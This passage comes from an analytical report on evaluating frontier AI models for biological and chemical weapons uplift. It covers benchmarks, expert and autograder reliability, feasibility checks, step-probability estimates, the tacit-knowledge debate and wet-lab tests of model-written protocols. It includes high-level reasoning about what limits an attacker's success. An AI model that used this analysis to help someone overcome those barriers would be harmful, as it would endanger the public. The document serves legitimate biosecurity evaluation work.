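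The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which the 15 specialists graded on holistic scales, has 1,010 open questions. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe how they selected these from more than 7,000 candidates, which came from web-based question writing, red teaming and existing question sets. They removed duplicates, checked quality and kept only questions with "uplift diagnosticity", meaning that a person with traditional search tools could not easily answer them. A question qualified if the information might not be on the web, needed more analysis than simple searches allow, or would take a long time to gather, or if a search had given an inaccurate answer.

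This filter takes the baseline into account when choosing questions, which most question sets don't do. A good answer to one of these questions is better evidence of uplift than a good answer to a question covered in every textbook. The evidence is still indirect, because the pilot study had no comparison group. The filter will also become less effective as search tools improve. The set has no answer key, which keeps the answers out of models' training data but means experts have to mark from their own knowledge.

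| Question set | Questions or tasks | Human experts | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, original | 322 | About 22% | 55–61% (latest models, May 2026) | Hindustan Times |
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, best of 13 open-weight models) | Reflection AI |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Below 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3, best of the same 13) | Reflection AI |
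| BenchBench-Protocol | 149 | Not measured | 59.2% of rubric points (Claude Opus 5, best of 9) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| BenchBench-Cloning | 65 | Not measured | 30.6% of attempts passed (GPT-6 Astra, best of 8) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | 1,010 | Not measured | Accuracy 7.32 and completeness 4.75 out of 10 (one unnamed model) | Ackerman and colleagues |

The percentages in the table measure different things. On BenchBench-Protocol, Claude Opus 5's 59.2 per cent is its average share of rubric points, which could come from many half-right answers or fewer excellent ones. The other eight models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. On BenchBench-Cloning, an almost correct protocol scored zero. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and without scores from human experts, nobody can say whether any of these results is good.

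Private question sets are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for 33 unpublished questions on biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) objects that the report's description doesn't show whether the questions required more than recalling facts. Publishing one sample question with its answer would help and would reveal little of the test.

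### Why a high score does not show a usable procedure

A procedure requires many correct decisions, but a multiple-choice question tests only one at a time. If a procedure depends on 20 decisions and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, only about 36 per cent of its procedures will be free of error (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The decisions also have to fit one another. In BenchBench-Cloning, models often designed two primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts) that were each suitable alone but could not work as a pair, an error that separate questions about each primer would have missed.

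Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 50.5 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' score, but only 5.4 per cent of its protocols passed in the cloning simulator. The tests cover different subjects, and the cloning tasks may be harder. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the first score might have expected expert-level protocols.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a similar gap in tests of biological risk. Models have reached the ceiling on written questions about ideation, the earliest stage of the threat chain, but the measured uplift across the whole chain remains low and uncertain.

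Cai (2025) reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio has confirmed in a laboratory that some model-written protocols work. He also calls the Virology Capabilities Test "pretty limited" because it covers only single exchanges and so misses any help a user gets from follow-up questions.

Fixed questions are most useful when models do badly on them. A model that cannot identify which of several changes would make a failed experiment work is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through an experiment. Once models outscore the experts, as they now do in virology, evaluators can no longer use the questions to rule out that kind of help and have to grade whole procedures.

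## Checking the reliability of human and automated graders

Two experts grading the same procedure with the same rubric sometimes disagree about whether it would work. Evaluators can prevent some of these disagreements by choosing and training graders carefully, and they should measure how often graders still disagree before relying on the marks. They should take the same steps with an autograder, a language model that scores answers in place of a human expert.

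### Choosing experts and hiding who wrote the answer

Experts should have practical experience of the task as well as knowledge of the subject. A geneticist who last handled bacteria at university may know why the plasmid exercise works and still miss a step that would kill the cells. For *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 research tasks from OpenAI, Liu, Ho and colleagues required the 173 scientists who wrote the tasks to have a relevant doctorate and at least two years' work in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. A separate group of 453 reviewers then assessed the tasks.

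Graders should also work blind, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote an answer. An expert who distrusts chatbots may hunt for mistakes in a model's answer, while an admirer may fill in its gaps. Chatbot answers have recognisable features, such as bold headings and a closing offer of more help, so removing the model's name isn't enough. Evaluators can put every answer into the same plain layout, mix in an equal number of human answers, and ask the graders afterwards to guess which were which. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding failed.

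In a trial, graders shouldn't know which participants had access to the model. Hong and colleagues used independent adjudication in their laboratory trial and registered their statistical analysis plan before unblinding, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the result.

Graders train by marking sample answers and comparing their marks with agreed ones. Before three administrative assistants graded school essays, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, gave them eight practice questions and showed them the correct scores. For technical answers, the practice set should include a fluent answer with a critical error and a roughly written one that works.

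At least two experts should then mark each answer independently. If they disagree about a critical error, averaging their marks makes no sense, because the plate either contains the antibiotic or it doesn't. Each expert should write down a reason and a reference, and if they still disagree, a third expert who is also blind should decide, a step called adjudication. Evaluators should keep the original marks, because agreement reached after a discussion is weak evidence of how reliably either expert would grade the next answer.

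### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts label 50 school protocols as workable or not.

| | Second expert: workable | Second expert: not workable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: workable | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| First expert: not workable | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

They agree on 38 protocols, so their raw agreement is 76 per cent. But they would agree on some protocols even if they handed out labels at random. The first expert says "workable" 54 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. By chance, both would say "workable" in 27 per cent of cases (0.54 × 0.50) and "not workable" in 23 per cent (0.46 × 0.50), which makes 50 per cent in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts filled:

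κ = (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between graders, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Values near 0.5 are common when experts judge open-ended work. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts checked whether answers met each item on a rubric and reached a kappa of 0.59.

With a kappa of 0.52, an evaluator can say that roughly half of the protocols look workable, but shouldn't rely on one expert's verdict about any particular one. The workable share could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if all 12 disputed protocols fail, to 64 per cent, if they all work, so a decision that depends on whether most of them work would have to wait for adjudication. Kappa is also uncertain in a sample this small, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.28 to 0.76. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the experts were right,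 because two people who learned from the same faulty textbook can make the same mistakes.

Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly every answer gets the same label. If two experts each fail 95 per cent of protocols, they will agree about 90 per cent of the time by chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts assessed the explanations an autograder gave for its marks. They agreed 66 per cent of the time, but chance agreement was 61 per cent, so kappa was only 0.12. Evaluators should therefore publish the table of counts along with kappa.

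For scales with several levels, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an autograder gave the same mark as a panel of experts on a five-level scale only 67 per cent of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.84 because most of the disagreements were small. The weights were squared, so a disagreement of one level counted a sixteenth as much as a disagreement of four. This weighting is too lenient if the pass mark lies between two neighbouring levels, because a one-level disagreement can then change a fail to a pass or the reverse.

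Simpler scales can reduce disagreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between people and autograders rose by about 20 percentage points when graders marked each item as met or not met, with no partial credit.

### Where expert graders go wrong

Graders may reward an answer for being fluent or long. Evaluators can test for the length bias by padding a few sound answers with true but useless sentences, then sending the original and padded versions to different graders. If the padded versions score higher, the graders are rewarding length.

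Experts also make mistakes outside their speciality, often without noticing that they have left it. A chemist may rightly approve the calcium solution in the plasmid exercise and then guess how long the cells need to recover. Graders should be able to mark an item as outside their field so the evaluator can send it to someone else. A detailed rubric also helps. Dev and colleagues had three research assistants, none with more than introductory college biology, grade 48 answers using rubrics that experts had written. Their marks differed from the experts' by an average of 19 per cent of the scale. But non-specialists may not know whether an alternative that the rubric doesn't list would work.

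Experts' probabilities are hardest to check for events that nobody has observed. For GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated yearly deaths from epidemics that lone attackers might cause. They gave low, middle and high figures to show how unsure they were. But there is no series of such attacks to compare the estimates with, and people who predict elections or wars well may not predict these deaths well.

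Experts' probability estimates are safer for comparing two plans than for stating how likely either is to succeed, but even comparisons can mislead. An expert who unknowingly doubles every probability would rate plans with real chances of 5 and 10 per cent at 10 and 20 per cent. The second plan would still look twice as likely to succeed, but the gap would grow from five percentage points to ten, which is enough to meet the practical part of Amazon's rule for material uplift.

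### RAND's two studies of autograders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so RAND has tested whether models can do it. The first study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used an autograder to score 11 models on biology questions and protocols for common laboratory techniques. Early checks suggested that the autograder applied the rubrics as well as human experts did. Persaud and colleagues called this finding preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study.

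The second study, by Dev and colleagues, compared five grading methods and five models on four datasets that people had already marked. One was the earlier study's set of 48 biology answers, each marked by three biologists with doctorates. The others were 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, 596 replies to harmful requests and 235 school essays. The study measured normalised error, which is the average difference between the autograder's mark and the human mark as a share of the scale. On a ten-point rubric, a difference of one point is an error of 10 per cent.

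In the simplest method, the autograder received the whole rubric, the question and the answer in one prompt and gave a mark. The table shows the normalised error, in per cent, with GPT-4.1 as the autograder. A dash marks a combination the study did not report.

| Method | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests | School essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
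| One rubric item at a time | 14.4 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | – | – | 23.5 | 13.6 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 | 13.1 |
| Prompt tuned on artificial answers | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 | 20.2 |
| Weaker autograder, whole rubric | – | 12.9 | 34.6 | 28.6 |
| Non-expert people | 18.7 | – | – | 15.9 |

The study's main result is that the single-rubric method cut normalised error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker autograders on the DNA orders and the harmful requests. The gain over people was smaller. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the administrative assistants', a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, the gap was about 5 points at first, but it shrank to 1.5 and was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. By the study's calculation,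 the biology comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more, so it doesn't show that the autograder and the non-experts were equally accurate.

The cost saving is much clearer. A research assistant took four hours and cost $240 to grade the biology set, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost about 16 cents, or 1,500 times less. At a crowd-work website's rates, human grading would still have cost 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These figures exclude the cost of the expert marks needed to check an autograder.

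Splitting a rubric into weighted sub-criteria did worse, most clearly on the harmful requests. Marking one item at a time made GPT-4.1 less accurate on biology but cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 26 to 16 per cent. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, and their evidence supports this for the average mark. But all five models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

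A low average error can also hide a missed critical error. In the ten-item plasmid rubric, an autograder that wrongly credited Answer A with adding the plasmid would differ from an expert by only one point out of ten, which is less than GPT-4.1's average error in biology. But it would pass a protocol that cannot work. Evaluators who need to find critical errors may prefer a separate mark for each item, even if the total is slightly less accurate.

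### Calibrating an autograder against experts

Evaluators calibrate an autograder by comparing its marks with experts' marks on a sample of answers and adjusting the prompt until the two are close enough. The sample should contain good and bad answers, sound alternatives that the rubric doesn't mention, and fluent answers with critical errors. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a university bioinformatics course, found that clear rubrics and marked examples helped.

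Evaluators should adjust the prompt on one part of the sample and measure accuracy on the rest, because a prompt can fit the answers it was tuned on too closely. Dev and colleagues suspect this happened with the prompts they tuned on artificial answers. In RAND's table, the error of those prompts on the real DNA orders was about five times that of the plain rubric.

The experts should mark the sample without seeing the autograder's marks. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, a security expert graded 60 checkpoints this way, and the weighted kappa between the expert's grades and the autograders' was 0.94. In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three experts instead reviewed an autograder's marks and reasons for 18 biomedical protocols and found 80 per cent of its assessments accurate. Reading a plausible reason first may have made them more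 willing to agree.

The choice of human verdict also affects how reliable an autograder appears. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an autograder that agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent. Agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other can also be weak evidence of reliability, because experts may often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts choosing the better of two research reports agreed with one another 58 per cent of the time, when chance would have given about 50. The autograder agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time.

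An autograder can rank answers roughly correctly and still score them too high. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score models' answers about chemistry and biology without knowing which model had written them. The experts agreed closely on how usable the harmful content was, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between numerical scores) of 0.85. The autograder's ranking was broadly similar to theirs (a rank correlation of 0.63), but its scores averaged 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only to rank models. If the danger threshold were 60, an answer that experts scored at 45 could be wrongly flagged as dangerous. Subtracting 18 points from every score would correct the average but not the errors in the ranking.

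An autograder can also agree well with human graders overall but grade one criterion badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested autograders on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human verdict, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion. Taking a majority vote of several models cancels out errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. In this study, a vote of three models reached a kappa of 0.74 overall, no better than the best single model at 0.75.

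*Evaluating AI performance on end-to-end data science projects* describes a quick first check, in which the researchers compared an autograder's marks with human marks on ten papers and tested whether repeated markings were consistent. Ten papers are too few to show whether an autograder makes rare but serious errors. Even if it caught the critical error in all of 30 faulty protocols, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

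Experts should review an autograder's grade when an answer is close to the threshold, when it uses a method the rubric doesn't cover, or when the autograder grades the same answer differently on repeated runs. They should also check the critical steps in a random sample of the answers it passes and fails, because an autograder can be consistently wrong. If a company will use the results to decide whether to release a model, people should read the answers those results depend on. Evaluators need to recalibrate the autograder when a new model arrives, since the model's mistakes may be subtler than those in the old sample.

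### When models outscore the experts

Checking an autograder against experts assumes that the experts are right. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on practical problems, even within the virologists' own specialities, and add that human experts "can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that leading models now beat human experts at finding errors in biological protocols, a task closer to grading.

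If a model is more accurate than the experts grading it, they will sometimes mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of true-or-false statements, an expert is right about 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 per cent of the statements, and the model will be right in 69 per cent of those disagreements (0.18 / 0.26). An evaluator who always sided with the expert would record all of these correct answers as errors and underestimate the model.

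Still, Zhang and colleagues did not test their comment about graders. In their study, the experts whose scores served as a comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. A grader can take longer, read the model's reasoning and check its references, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. One sensible procedure is to have experts mark an answer first, then show them any objections from a model and let them revise the mark with a written reason. This uses the model's ability to find errors but leaves the final mark to the experts.

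Evaluators can also use a panel so that they rely less on any one expert's opinion. This helps if the members make different mistakes. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but if they all learned the same wrong rule, a majority vote won't correct it. Liu and colleagues required each task to have either a verifiable answer or at least 90 per cent agreement among experts. This requirement makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it may exclude disputed questions on which a model could be more accurate than the experts.

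Graders can use published results instead of opinion when someone has already done the experiment. *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the outcomes of studies in physics, biology and chemistry, using 405 questions drawn from work published after March 2025. The grader only has to compare each prediction with the reported outcome. But a published result can be wrong, and a model trained after publication may have seen it.

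Running the procedure is the most direct test if the procedure is harmless and the person running it is skilled enough that a failure reflects the protocol and not their technique. One run is not enough, because sound protocols in biology sometimes fail. If a good version of the plasmid exercise works 80 per cent of the time, a single run will fail 20 per cent of the time, but three runs in a row will all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. For a dangerous procedure, evaluators can run only harmless substitutes or separate steps, and experts still have to judge whether success with those would carry over to the full procedure.

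## Judging whether a chemistry or biology answer could be carried out

A correct procedure is workable only for someone who can get what it requires and carry out its steps. So after grading an answer for correctness, experts review it again to judge whether the chosen user could follow it with their budget, workspace, training and time.

### Eight checks on a correct answer

The table applies eight checks to a pupil who tries the plasmid exercise alone.

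| Check | What the expert asks | In the plasmid exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Can this person get everything, in usable condition? | Some suppliers sell only to schools, and the cells may spoil in the post |
| Equipment | Does the person have the machines, or something that would do instead? | A pan of warm water and a thermometer can replace a heating block |
| Skill | Which movements and judgements does the text leave out? | How to open a plate without letting dust in |
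| Money | What does the whole job cost, including failed batches? | The pupil may need a second kit |
| Time | Do the materials last as long as the work takes? | Plates dry out if the pupil can work only at weekends |
| Safety | Could an accident hurt the person or end the work? | The pupil has to disinfect the plates afterwards |
| Being noticed | Who would see the work and ask about it? | A parent finds the plates |
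| Recovery | Can the person tell that a step failed, and repair it? | An empty plate doesn't show whether the cells died or never took up the plasmid |

Some of these problems end the attempt, and others only make it slower or more expensive. A pupil who can't buy the plasmid is stuck, but one without an incubator can leave the plates in a warm cupboard and wait longer. Before deciding that a problem would end the attempt, the expert should check whether the answer gives a way round it and, if not, whether the user would think of one.

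The most important check varies by field. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes a model that researchers had adjusted to favour toxic compounds. It generated known chemical warfare agents, but making them takes expertise, specialised equipment and controlled ingredients that most non-state groups can't get. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that much of the equipment used in biology is common in laboratories, so skill is a larger part of the barrier there.

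A model's answer may also help with practical problems outside the synthesis itself, such as obtaining materials or purifying the product. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) classifies its chemistry questions on these topics separately from those on synthesis. A chemist who marks only the synthesis would miss this help.

### Where a model could help in production

Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, considers how a model could help at any stage of nuclear, missile, chemical or biological production. It might break the process into steps, give technical assistance, write code to simulate a step, design a part, or send a design to a manufacturer. Stewart doesn't use a single list of stages because the processes differ too much. The nuclear process alone runs from mining uranium to manufacturing the weapon, and each stage requires its own expertise.

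Stewart thought a model would add little by breaking a process into steps, because books and websites probably do it already. Technical assistance, by contrast, deals with the user's own problem. His example is someone who cuts a metal part on a machine and asks the model about flaws in the part's surface. When he wrote, models could already diagnose problems from text, and he expected them to do so from images and video soon.

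According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than experts on written troubleshooting questions, on which experts averaged 44 per cent. In mid-2025, models also outperformed experts for the first time at answering beginners' questions about pictures of laboratory problems, such as a contaminated dish.

These results matter most for the recovery check. An expert who marks an answer as failing because it doesn't explain an empty plate should consider whether the user could get the explanation by sending the model a photograph. Follow-up questions help much less with the materials check, since a model that explains what went wrong with the plasmid still can't supply another one. Language models graded the written troubleshooting answers. Even a good diagnosis doesn't show that a beginner could carry out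 the repair.

### Why one expert cannot judge the whole plan

A technical expert judges whether a procedure would work if a competent person followed it, while an operational expert judges whether a particular person could carry it out with what they have and without being stopped. People learn to make these judgements in different jobs. A university biologist, for example, may have a storeroom and a technician who services the incubator, and may forget that a pupil at home has neither.

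Even the technical part may need several people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that every stage of a biological weapons programme takes different expertise. Someone who knows how to grow an organism may know little about the engineering that comes later.

Some questions need both technical and operational experts. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, notes that laboratory equipment constantly drifts out of calibration and breaks. A secret laboratory that calls a repair service may expose itself. A biologist can estimate how often a machine would need repair, and a police officer can estimate how likely a repair visit is to raise suspicion. Evaluators can combine their knowledge by having technical experts list the purchases, repairs and working hours each step would require, then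 giving that list to operational experts.

Experienced scientists may also overlook what a text leaves out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that people can be unaware of some of the actions that make their experiments work. An expert who reads "mix gently" remembers the right movement and doesn't notice that the text never describes it. If the procedure has a harmless version, evaluators can watch someone with the chosen user's background try it and note each point where that person has to guess.

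### Multiplying the chances of the steps

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that nobody had shown in detail how better access to information changes the risk across the whole threat chain.

Suppose a school project has five steps. An expert gives a beginner a 90 per cent chance at each of the first three, 50 per cent at the fourth and 30 per cent at the fifth. Each figure is the chance of getting through that step once the earlier ones have worked, so the chance of finishing is their product:

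0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.109, or 10.9 per cent

| Change | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9% |
| One of the 90 per cent steps becomes certain | 12.2% |
| All three 90 per cent steps become certain | 15.0% |
| The weakest step improves from 30 to 60 per cent | 21.9% |
| The beginner can run the whole project three times | 29.3% |
| The beginner can try every step up to three times | 57.3% |

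Doubling the chance of success at the weakest step doubles the overall chance of success, while raising one of the 90 per cent steps to 100 per cent increases it by only a ninth. A very good answer about the easy steps may therefore help less than a rough hint about the hardest one.

Errors in the estimates multiply too. If the expert's estimate for each step is a fifth too high, the true chance of finishing is 4.4 per cent, and the expert has overstated that chance by a factor of about 2.5.

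The last two rows of the table show how much it helps to notice a failure immediately. A beginner who finds out only at the end that something went wrong has to start again, and has a 29 per cent chance of at least one success in three independent runs. A beginner who notices each failure at once and repeats only that step has a 57 per cent chance, with at most three attempts at any step.

Olvera calculates that seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each give less than a 1 per cent chance of success. She concludes that the odds would stay extremely low for an unskilled person even if a model helped with some of the steps. But her figure allows only one attempt at each step. Allowing up to three raises the chance of success to 39 per cent. Olvera gives reasons to doubt that people could retry so freely: biological materials spoil, testing them can contaminate them, and a person who skips the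 tests may discover a fault only three steps later. An evaluator should estimate those limits separately, because the multiplication doesn't include them.

Repeated attempts also help less when they fail for the same reason. The 30 per cent success rate at the weakest step might mean that three beginners in ten understand the step and the other seven never will. In that case, three attempts at every step would raise the chance of finishing to only 26 per cent, not 57. A wrong instruction has the same effect, because following it again leads to the same failure.

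Success at one step can also depend on success at another. Suppose the expert had instead estimated separately what share of all beginners could manage each of the last two steps. If the 30 per cent who can do the fifth step can all do the fourth, then 30 per cent can do both, not 15 per cent, and the total rises to 21.9 per cent. If nobody can do both, perhaps because the fourth step uses up the time needed for the fifth, the total is zero. Experts avoid this problem by estimating each step assuming the earlier ones have worked.

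The chance of being noticed also limits how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt carries a 20 per cent chance that someone ends the project for good before the attempt finishes, a beginner who could otherwise keep trying indefinitely would have only about a 30 per cent chance of ever succeeding. A suspicious supplier or a police visit could end the project in this way.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

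The estimate for the hardest step often depends on how much tacit knowledge the step requires, and researchers disagree about how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is.

The historical case that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier began with nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that building a bomb depends on knowledge that people carry with them. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapon. In The Independent, they recall that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected the design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand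 staff.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about biology. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed by a Russian institute, but took five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the method to the site took three more years of testing. She distinguishes individuals' personal knowledge from a team's communal knowledge, which no single member has in full and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

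This is strong evidence that a written protocol may not be enough even for a well-supplied organisation. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a model, unlike a protocol, can answer questions. The plant was also trying to produce a weapon for a state, whereas a small group might attempt something simpler.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* adds the case of Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had an estimated $1 billion and its own microbiologists, but when it sprayed what it thought was anthrax from a rooftop, it harmed nobody. A reader who has worked with DNA commented that Olvera exaggerates how delicate most laboratory work is, and that the cult was unusually incompetent. We can't tell from this one case whether the attack failed because the work is delicate or because the cult was incompetent.

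The most direct challenge to the historical view came from SecureBio in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that are easy to learn and skills that take years. They arrange them by how long a novice would need:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
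| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to other equipment or another scale | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement in the lower part of the table is a real barrier to novices, but they claim that the simplest path to biological misuse takes only basic skills. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition, each year, as evidence that these skills are attainable. They add that many protocols tolerate some user error.

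The degrees and the competition show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so these examples are weaker evidence of what someone could do alone and in secret. SecureBio also cites teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. That is closer to working alone and in secret, but successful amateurs are easier to hear about than those who gave up.

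Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article offers two replies to this kind of argument. First, a protocol has to change when it moves to a new place, because the water, equipment and people are different. SecureBio's table lists making those changes as a skill that takes months to years to learn. Second, producing an organism is only one stage, and somebody has to make all the stages fit together. Both sides could be right about different steps, so the dispute depends largely on whether the simplest harmful route needs any of the skills that take this long to learn. SecureBio says it does not, but outsiders can't check that without details that nobody should publish.

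The dispute over what amateurs could do in a laboratory began before chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* recounts warnings from 2003 and 2008 that amateurs would soon be able to engineer organisms at home, and lists the danger from amateurs among the field's myths. Those who doubt the current warnings can point to that record. But earlier tools could not suggest why an experiment had failed based on a photograph of it. In 2024, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* held that models could not yet transfer the tacit knowledge needed to develop weapons, but that this might change.

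Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which covers both knowledge that nobody has put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can. A model may be able to supply much of the first kind, such as the likely reasons for an empty plate, by combining scattered advice, but it can't practise a hand movement for the user. Evaluators should therefore say which skill a step requires and how long the chosen user would take to learn it alone, instead of marking the step down for "tacit knowledge".

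### Trying model-written protocols at the bench

The UK AI Security Institute scores model-written protocols on paper and has tried a selection of them in a laboratory. According to *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, a model writes step-by-step instructions for a complex task, and an autograder scores them from 0 to 10. To earn a given score, a protocol must also meet all the requirements for the lower scores. The institute calls a protocol feasible if it scores 5 or above, since one that scores lower lacks something fundamental and would fail. A separate mark gives partial credit, so evaluators can tell a protocol with one serious gap from one that is poor throughout.

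One harmless task was to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread through its pollen. The autograder rated 86 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. When experts checked a small sample of the answers it had rated feasible from the models tested, they downgraded more than 70 per cent.

The protocol often named only a general type of vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene, but the rubric required a specific one. The experts applied the rubric strictly, so the disagreement doesn't show how many of the protocols would have failed. The omission could be minor for a plant biologist, who could probably choose a vector, but critical for a beginner, who might not know what to order.

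Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether scores for written instructions predict how much the instructions would help in a laboratory, where people have to work out why an experiment failed. The institute's trends report says that models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024 and that the institute then verified selected protocols in a wet lab. This shows that at least some model-written protocols work, but the report's account of this check doesn't say how many protocols the institute tried or how many failed. To find out whether 5 is the right pass mark, evaluators would also have to run protocols that scored 3 or 4 and see whether they fail.

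According to the report, models also struggled at an earlier step, designing the whole plasmid. They could find the DNA sequences for it in online databases, but made mistakes such as joining them in the wrong order.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes one bench test in more detail. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method for putting a harmless gene into a plasmid and the plasmid into bacteria. Over five rounds, the model proposed 44 versions of the step that joins the DNA. Scientists ran them, counted the colonies and gave the model the results. The model also proposed 13 ways of getting the plasmid into the cells.

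The best version of the joining step produced 2.6 times as many correct colonies as the original method, and the best cell treatment produced 36 times as many. Together they produced 79 times as many, which the scientists confirmed in three repeated experiments.

The scientists had tested each version only once, and when they retested the best eight, many did less well. The highest of 44 single measurements tend to include some that were lucky. An evaluator who runs each protocol once and reports the best one would make the same mistake.

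A robot then followed the standard method and one of the improved versions. Its improvement was 2.13-fold, similar to the scientists' 2.39-fold, but it got about a tenth as many colonies as they did. OpenAI suggests that the robot's handling of liquids, temperature and cells needs work. The same instructions can therefore give very different yields depending on who or what carries them out.

GPT-5 started from a method that already worked, and trained scientists did the lab work. They postponed any version that required special materials they didn't have in stock, which removed part of the difficulty of getting materials. The study is good evidence that a model can improve a protocol for experts, but it doesn't show that a beginner could use the result.

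Robots may eventually do some of the work that beginners can't. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, all the models tested did better than the median human expert at writing code for a liquid-handling robot, and two got a perfect score on every run. SecureBio attributes this partly to how well such methods are documented online. The user would still need the robot, the materials and a way to deal with problems while the robot was working.

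### From a harmless protocol to a harmful one

A successful bench test shows that the instructions were good enough for the people who followed them, using their equipment. If they followed the text exactly, the test also rules out a critical error in the instructions for that procedure. Evaluators who want to apply the result to a harmful procedure have to repeat the eight checks, because suppliers may refuse to sell the materials, accidents may be far more dangerous, and an attacker can't ask a colleague for help.

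Experts can't carry out a harmful procedure to check whether it works. Hindustan Times reports that making components of a biological weapon to show that an AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A Microsoft team designed altered DNA sequences on a computer for a study of security screening, but made none of them after being warned that others might see this as pursuing weapons. The newspaper adds that dangerous organisms may need different handling from the harmless ones used in published experiments.

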